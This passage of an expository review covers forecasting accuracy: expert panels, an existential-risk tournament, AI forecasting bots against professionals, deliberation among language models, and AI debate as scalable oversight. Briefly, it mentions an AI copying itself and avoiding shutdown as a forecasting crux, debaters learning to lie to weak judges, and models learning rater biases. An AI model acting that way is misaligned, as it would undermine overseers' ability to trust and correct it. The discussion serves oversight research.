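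The performance-weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower. On new questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts but less well calibrated. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision. An engineer designing a dam may prefer a range that is too wide to one that is too narrow. Cooke also helped run the comparison, which tested the forecasts on other calibration questions rather than on the quantities the panels had met to estimate.

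The repliCATS researchers tried a related idea by giving participants a quiz on statistics and research methods beforehand. Wintle and colleagues report some evidence that people who knew more about statistics were more accurate. They also found that people who considered a wider variety of reasons made better judgments.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held a much larger panel from June to October 2022. Its 169 members, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, judged threats to humanity's survival from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes. Karger explains the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

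The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made private forecasts.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members revised their forecasts again.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Every participant gave probabilities of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. They explained their forecasts at every stage, writing about five million words in total.

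The organisers rewarded persuasion with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. They also set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers used the reciprocal scoring described earlier for long-term questions. Participants gave their own opinion without any reward, and also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. An earlier experiment by Karger and others supports this approach for questions that resolve soon. They randomly assigned 1,500 members of the public to receive no reward for accuracy, money for predicting the outcome, or money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two groups rewarded for accuracy did about equally well, and both were more accurate than the other group. However,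 nobody knows whether superforecasters' answers are a good target for questions about the distant future.

### How little the two sides converged

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
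|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |

The groups agreed almost exactly on natural causes such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, so experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything. Anyone can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from their long record, but no comparable record exists for AI.

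On extinction caused by AI, the experts began at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. Both groups lowered their forecasts, and the gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. By lowering their forecasts, the superforecasters moved away from the experts' view. Karger doubts that the narrowing shows persuasion, because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither group materially changed the other's views.

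The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. One possible explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when there is little risk that events will soon prove them wrong. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

Some participants blame the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. He knew his dozen teammates mostly as anonymous usernames. Another wanted to arrange calls to explore disagreements properly. Anonymity may protect people from pressure to conform, but here it also seems to have reduced their interest in working together.

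Karger describes exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates and a superforecaster replied that they were only one philosopher's opinion. These exchanges add no evidence about the risk itself.

The experts were also an unusual group. They volunteered for a four-month project, and about 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks negligible, so selection affected that group too. We therefore can't infer from the medians what experts in general believe.

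The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median probability of 2% for extinction caused by AI. When the researchers showed them the probabilities of several rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. That change is proportionally much larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%. The second answer isn't necessarily better, because some people chose the lowest number on the list. The researchers haven't run this test on experts or superforecasters, who may be harder to sway.

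### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Three questions were about scores on standard AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

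| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these aren't independent tests of judgment. Someone who expects AI to improve more slowly than it does will probably underestimate its scores in both mathematics and reading. The table is good evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious about AI in this period, but weaker evidence that experts will predict the next period better.

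The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology because they expected faster progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

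Across all 38 questions, experts working within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, and could have been due to chance. The experts and superforecasters both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other. But the median did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

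The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but its correlations with people's estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Luck in the accuracy scores is probably only part of the reason. If each question measures skill as well here as in the Good Judgment Project, a record of 38 questions has a reliability of about 0.59 to 0.70. A true correlation of 0.30 would then be measured as about 0.24, which a group of this size could usually detect. But many people answered fewer questions, so a weak correlation could easily have gone undetected.

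### What divides people who are worried about AI from sceptics

In *The Extinction Tournament*, a July 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed the failure to converge. He argued that many participants had probably never met the case for AI risk before, and couldn't absorb it while working on a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a study that bears on his objection, in April and May 2023, with a smaller group that discussed only AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

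The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

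A group of AI-risk sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

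The researchers also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

This question would probably do little to reduce the disagreement. If someone gives a crux probability c, her present estimate of the risk must equal

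c × (estimate if it happens) + (1 − c) × (estimate if it doesn't).

According to Karger, the sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the formula implies that they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the result, because they thought the finding was so unlikely. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

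The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI becomes dangerous and how well society responds.

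The two groups based these forecasts on different ideas about what counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. More discussion of AI may not settle this disagreement, because each side applies a general rule that has often worked well elsewhere.

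Personality may matter as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, which could mean that they were more conscientious. This is only suggestive, because the study had just 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. Even if the sceptics were more conscientious, that would not show which side was right.

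Persuasion is also limited on topics other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their academic opponents on a joint study. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

### How panels compare with the tournament experiments

Unlike most tournaments and laboratory studies, panels have real experts answer questions that organisations care about. But they lack much of the evidence needed to judge whether discussion improves accuracy. Hemming and colleagues had 14 questions with known answers, repliCATS had 25 and the persuasion tournament had 38, compared with several hundred in the Good Judgment Project. The participants were volunteers or people the organisers already knew. Everyone in the persuasion tournament took part in the discussions, so nobody can say how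 accurate they would have been alone.

In both the panels and the tournaments, combining many forecasts improved accuracy more than picking the right kind of person, and expert status alone didn't make someone a better forecaster. The AI questions were a partial exception, because specialists had a clear advantage over people with excellent records in forecasting geopolitics.

Discussion had different effects in the Good Judgment Project and the persuasion tournament. Teams in the Good Judgment Project beat people working alone, probably in part because teammates could share news about events a few weeks away. Participants in the persuasion tournament had no such news about 2100, so they mostly exchanged arguments that the other side already knew or didn't trust.

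The discussion may still have been useful even though they didn't agree. Lasting disagreement may have kept their errors from becoming more alike, which makes a median more accurate. To test whether discussion helps, an organiser could randomly assign half of the next panel to forecast alone, then compare the accuracy of the two halves' medians once the short-term questions resolve.

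## AI forecasters and deliberation among models

Most studies of human panels can't show how the same group would have forecast without discussion. This is easier to find out with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can control what each model reads and record its forecasts before and after an exchange with other models. The results' relevance to skilled human teams depends partly on how well the models forecast.

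Until recently, language models forecast badly. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models answered 65% of forecasting questions correctly, compared with 92% for combined human forecasts. They also cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not significantly beat a random baseline. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested newer models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The models' Brier scores appeared better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

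### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, makes a stronger claim. ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of AI forecasters, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about published figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and are often about one-off events.

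The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for recent news. Several models then forecast, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce the final probability. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (one-sided p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16).

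AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, but those questions partly test looking up figures and calculating base rates, which software does quickly. In the new results, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute says the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead.

Superforecasters last took part in the comparison in 2024. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems, and it says this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

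Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable, since discussion might have made the human forecasts more accurate. But the gain would probably be smaller than Good Judgment suggests, because it cites the advantage of teams over individuals. ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median, which already benefits from combining many people's forecasts.

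Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems are forecasting or just copying market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies a good market will score well, but it adds nothing for anyone who can already see the price, and it has nothing to copy when no market exists. Nobody has shown that Cassi's system copies market prices.

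Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily, and superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market put it slightly above 90%, and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have scored almost as well, at 0.013 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The US central bank makes about eight of these decisions a year, so the test is too small and too narrow to show who forecasts better in general.

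### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of ten bots, which are programs that use one or more language models to research questions and submit forecasts. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their records and picks the ten bots that score best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions can't help a bot get into the team. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

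The teams' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

The score is the bots' logarithmic score minus the professionals', multiplied by 100. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score −28.8. If it doesn't, the bots score 69.3, because they gave the actual outcome 40% and the professionals gave it only 20%. One surprising outcome can therefore offset more than two expected ones.

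The table shows the bot team's average score per question. Negative scores mean that the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
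| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 would mean a probability about 0.3% lower.

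### Why the result doesn't prove equality

The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such tournaments. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good. A tournament with very few questions would usually show no significant difference either, even if one team were much better.

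The confidence interval is more informative because it includes a lead of about 6 points for either the professionals or the bots. A gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the summer interval in the table.

An organiser who wanted to show that the teams are equal for practical purposes would first have to decide how large a gap matters, then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 3 points either way, neither season in 2026 would pass. Narrowing the summer interval enough to pass would take more than four times as many questions, even if the measured gap were zero.

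The evidence that the gap has shrunk is much stronger, because the whole interval for spring 2026 is above the whole interval for April to June 2025. The results no longer match Metaculus's report, cited by Good Judgment, that its professionals have led "by a large margin" in every competition. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might overtake its professionals by mid-2027. If they do, people who check AI forecasts will need some advantage other than greater accuracy.

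In spring 2026, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the 99 shared questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, the professionals would have won that many less than 1% of the time. The teams' average scores were still close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid rare, large errors might therefore not prefer the professionals.

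Individual professionals also did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots caught up mostly when Metaculus combined their forecasts, possibly because the professionals could see each other's forecasts and exchange comments, while the bots worked separately. Discussion may have made the professionals individually more accurate but left less for averaging to improve. Metaculus didn't have a group of professionals who worked alone, so it can't test this.

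### Public contests and untested questions

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third, a result it calls a statistical dead heat. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by August, with the summer Cup still in progress, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first.

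The Cup has only about fifty questions, too few to rank the leading contestants reliably. Even a clear win would show only that one AI system did well in one season. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the placings to exhibition results rather than to those of a strict head-to-head test.

He plausibly attributes the improvement to research speed, since an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He used to think judgment mattered more in forecasting, but now suspects that people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. He also says AI systems still misapply probability, rely too much on their own reasoning and fail to open some web pages.

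Nearly all of this evidence concerns the near future. The spring FutureEval questions, for example, all resolved between January and May, and covered topics such as Tesla's car deliveries in a quarter and the average price of petrol in April. Good performance on such questions is only weak evidence of accuracy about events decades away, on which even people with excellent short-term records disagree widely.

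Conditional forecasts are harder to test, whatever their time horizon. A government may want to know how inflation would change under two different budgets, but it will pass only one of them, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. ForecastBench and FutureEval provide little evidence of how well AI systems answer such questions.

FutureEval also doesn't test how well forecasters follow a developing story. Metaculus (2026) notes that its normal bot tournaments don't require updates, and each question is open to the bots for only 90 minutes. In the Good Judgment Project, teams had their largest advantage near the deadline, when members could share news. A test with months of updating might therefore favour human teams, or it might favour software that can check the news every hour.

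### What makes one bot better than another

Metaculus can vary one feature of a bot and keep the rest the same, which is harder to do with people. In spring 2026, it entered eight models in two versions each, one of which reasoned more before answering. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen 0.4% of the time. The pairs weren't fully independent, though, because they answered the same questions.

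People who spend longer on a question also tend to forecast more accurately, but they may differ from other forecasters in many other ways. Metaculus controlled the amount of reasoning, so its result is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the improvement, at least in language models.

Metaculus also measured how team size affects bots' accuracy. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at about fifty bots. The pattern was stronger in summer, when the top ten scored −0.26 and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

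Selecting the best forecasters helps when the weaker ones add more error than averaging removes, as happened here. The full pool had many weak bots, and a median counts them equally with the strong ones. Many of the bots were also alike. Metaculus ran 65 of the spring entrants itself with nearly the same instructions, and eleven of those used the same model with different search methods. A larger pool of equally good and more varied bots might not have this problem.

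### Letting models read each other's forecasts

None of these tournaments tested discussion between bots. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested it on 202 yes-or-no questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament, using models in groups of three. Each model first forecast alone, then read all three forecasts with the reasoning behind them, criticised them and forecast again. The researchers compared each group's median forecast before and after the discussion. Both medians came from the same three models, so the comparison shows whether discussion improves on combining independent forecasts.

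Some groups had three different models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others had three copies of one model. The researchers gave the members of each group either the same background information or a different piece each. They measured accuracy by log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Models in the group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
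|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Identical | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Identical | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Discussion reduced log loss by about 4% in groups of different models that had the same information. The probability that a group typically gave to the actual outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. This gain equals 2 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, which is more than the professionals' lead in either season of 2026.

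A second attempt alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the identical models also had one and didn't improve. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the reasoning they share may only repeat what each had already produced.

The evidence is still weak. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for running four tests, and a p-value of 0.017 would narrowly miss the usual corrected threshold of 0.0125. The contrast between different and identical models is somewhat stronger. When all models had the same information, discussion improved the forecasts of different models by 0.020 and worsened those of identical models by 0.020. These effects differ by about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of groups as independent.

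The experiment couldn't show whether discussion helps models pool what they know, because groups had little to gain from sharing the background information. Models that received all of it were not significantly more accurate than models that received none. Gemini Pro 2.5, one of the three forecasting models, had written it by summarising comments on Metaculus.

### Giving models different evidence

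Li and colleagues tested pooling more directly. They collected 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and up to 30 documents on each. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all read the half of the documents that seemed most relevant. The researchers divided the rest among the copies, so each had evidence the others hadn't seen. The copies forecast, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The table gives Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale.

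| Evidence and exchange | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One model, all the documents | 0.201 |
| Three copies, divided documents, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Three copies, divided documents, exchange of forecasts only | 0.211 |
| Three copies, divided documents, one exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| Three copies, divided documents, two exchanges of forecasts and reasons | 0.196 |
| Three copies, same documents, one exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.193 |

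Here identical models did benefit from discussion, apparently because each could contribute something useful. Exchanging forecasts without reasons didn't help, probably because a number alone doesn't show the evidence behind it.

A second exchange made the forecasts worse. Li and colleagues think one exchange passes on most of the private evidence, and that the copies mainly converge on a consensus after that. One exchange removed at least 90% of the variation between the copies' forecasts when they all had the same documents, and 73% when the documents were divided by relevance.

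They conclude that differences in evidence produce most of the benefit of discussion, but their repeat runs make this less certain. The score of 0.178 comes from a single run. Over three runs, the same method averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is close to the 0.193 for copies that all read the same documents. The benefit of exchanging reasons is more certain. Across repeated runs, it improved the average score from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4 mini, from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 0.209 to 0.204 for a weaker model, Llama 4 Scout.

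The method of combining forecasts mattered too. Li and colleagues gave more weight to forecasts further from 50%. If three copies forecast 90%, 60% and 50%, their simple average is 67%, while this method gives 87%. Weighting the copies equally worsened the score from 0.178 to 0.196.

The evidence for the method is that the most extreme quarter of forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 95% of cases, compared with 63% for the least extreme quarter. But on easy questions every copy gives an extreme and correct forecast, so this comparison doesn't show that the most extreme copy in a group is the most likely to be right. Discussions among people can go wrong when the most confident member is not the most accurate.

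Together, the two experiments suggest that organisations could improve team forecasts by giving members different things to read and having them explain their forecasts once, before they converge. People may respond differently than models, because they can tire, defer to a senior colleague or stop making an effort. But the results fit the theory that discussion improves a combined forecast when it brings out something that not everyone knew.

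### People forecasting with AI help

Mixed groups of people and AI systems could combine different strengths. Earlier attempts gained little from the machines. In the 2019 Hybrid Forecasting Competition, for example, statistical forecasts added almost nothing to one group's lead. Language models can help in more ways because they can take part in the discussion.

Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, tested this with groups of four or five baseball fans. The groups had four and a half minutes in an online chat to forecast either which team would win a game or whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line. An AI agent followed the chat in a randomly chosen half of the groups, searched the internet for facts the group seemed to lack and posted them without being asked. Groups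 that had the agent for one question worked without it on the next.

| Forecast | Correct with the agent | Correct without it | Effect of the agent on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 76.4% | 60.0% | 25% lower (p = 0.006) |
| Total runs | 41.2% | 44.9% | No significant change (p = 0.48) |
| Both | 59.4% | 52.9% | Not reported |

The result for winners is promising, but when forecasts of winners and runs are combined, the difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.34 on a simple test that treats the forecasts as independent). Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent helps only people who already know something about the task, since the fans seemed to be guessing about runs. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The study also covered only 34 games, and several groups forecast each one.

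Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company that supplied the chat platform and the agents. The platform's software worked out each group's forecast from what its members wrote, instead of asking them for probabilities. An independent team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result, although neither fact makes it wrong.

The control groups had no agent, so the experiment can't separate the value of the agent's participation in the conversation from the value of the facts it found. A page of the same facts, handed out before the discussion, might have worked as well. In a survey afterwards, 77% of participants thought they had forecast better with the agent, but their impressions are poor evidence of accuracy. In an earlier study, from 2024, 85% of participants thought an agent that only answered questions had strengthened their group's decisions,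 but the study did not adequately measure forecasting accuracy.

The experiment also had no condition in which the AI system forecast alone. Beating an unaided human group was a reasonable aim when AI systems were much less accurate than people. Now that the best bots score close to professionals, a mixed group also needs to beat the AI system alone to show that the people improve accuracy. The Metaculus results don't show whether a mixed group would do that either. Top forecasters already use AI for research, according to Telling the Future, so some of the professionals may have had AI help.

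## Skilled people as judges of AI outputs

AI systems may now forecast about as well as professionals, but people still decide which AI answers to trust and which to reward. Forecasters estimate what will happen, whereas these judges decide whether an AI system's answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. Some researchers hope that the methods used to find and improve good forecasters could also be used to find and improve good judges.

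### Why AI training depends on human judgement

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several responses to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then train the language model to write responses that the second model rates highly. This process can pass the judges' mistakes on to the language model. For example, if judges tend to prefer long, confident answers, the language model learns to write them, whether or not they are correct.

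*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also choose training data, audit finished systems and oversee them in use. It lists five weaknesses in this supervision: people's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and they often lack the expertise to check an answer. Forecasting research may help with bias and reasoning, but it can't settle whose values should prevail.

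Judges' lack of expertise becomes more serious as AI improves. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and debate is one proposed solution.

### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to the same question, and a person reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers reward the winning system in training, which encourages each system to expose the other's mistakes. The judge needs less expertise than someone working out the answer alone, because the debaters point out the claims she should check.

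In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, the judge picks Bali. She doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution herself.

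They also tried a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One tells the truth about it and the other lies, and both mark areas of the image to support their case. At the end, each may show the judge a single pixel. The honest player usually won in informal games, by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel could expose the lie. Irving and Askell doubt that this result would hold for AI. A judge can catch a human liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, but an AI system might invent details as quickly as it reports true ones.

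Training AI systems through debate rewards honesty only if the judge picks the honest debater more than half the time. Suppose the winner scores 1 and the loser −1, and the judge picks the honest debater with probability p. The honest debater then scores 2p − 1 on average. If p is 60%, the honest debater averages 0.2 and the lying one −0.2. If p is 40%, the scores are reversed and training teaches the systems to lie.

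### The superjudge proposal

Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies whatever abilities the judge starts with. A strong judge can follow arguments she couldn't have thought of and set aside a bias once a debater points it out, but a weak judge accepts arguments that reinforce her biases, so the debaters learn to supply them. Debate would then help above some threshold of judging ability and do harm below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it.

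Irving and Askell didn't know whether ordinary people are above the threshold, so they looked to the Good Judgment Project for a way to improve the odds. The project had identified people who forecast unusually well, and had found that training and teamwork both made forecasters more accurate. They proposed that researchers try to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

The proposal's account of the forecasting evidence is slightly too favourable. According to the proposal, superforecasters stayed accurate without regressing to the mean, but much of that persistence may have come from their training and elite teammates. The proposal could still work if judging skill were only moderately stable, but it requires that some people judge reliably better than others, that organisers can identify them, and that their skill extends to subjects on which nobody can test them.

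### Experiments with human judges

The results of early debate experiments depended on what the debaters knew that the judge didn't. As Carro and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions in two studies from 2022. Michael and colleagues (2023) then gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar setup and found that debate helped both people and weaker AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy.

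Debate has an advantage when a text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters can quote facts from it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when no text was hidden, debate didn't consistently beat asking AI judges the question directly.

In two later experiments, judges already had opinions on the questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a study of 507 people, covering ten scientific and technological subjects few people know well. About half the participants began with a false belief about their subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. In the debate conditions, each person judged one specific claim, read a debate about it between two copies of the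 language model Claude Opus 4.5, and judged it again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Study | What people were given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream views | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
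| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with a group discussion to follow | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with an AI discussion to follow | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Advisers in Carro and colleagues' study argued for the true and the false answer equally often, so a judge who always believed them would have been right half the time. Consultancy is therefore an easy baseline to beat, but it is still a useful comparison because people who rate AI answers usually see a persuasive case for an answer without anyone arguing against it.

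The 16-point gain may overstate the benefit of debate, because it comes from the group that started at 41.3%, and such an unusually low score would tend to rise on a second attempt anyway. The two groups that read a debate before a discussion gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Average accuracy across the three groups rose from 48% to 58%. By the formula above, an honest debater would earn about 0.16 per debate with such judges, which is a weak signal in favour of the truth.

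### When debaters use rhetoric

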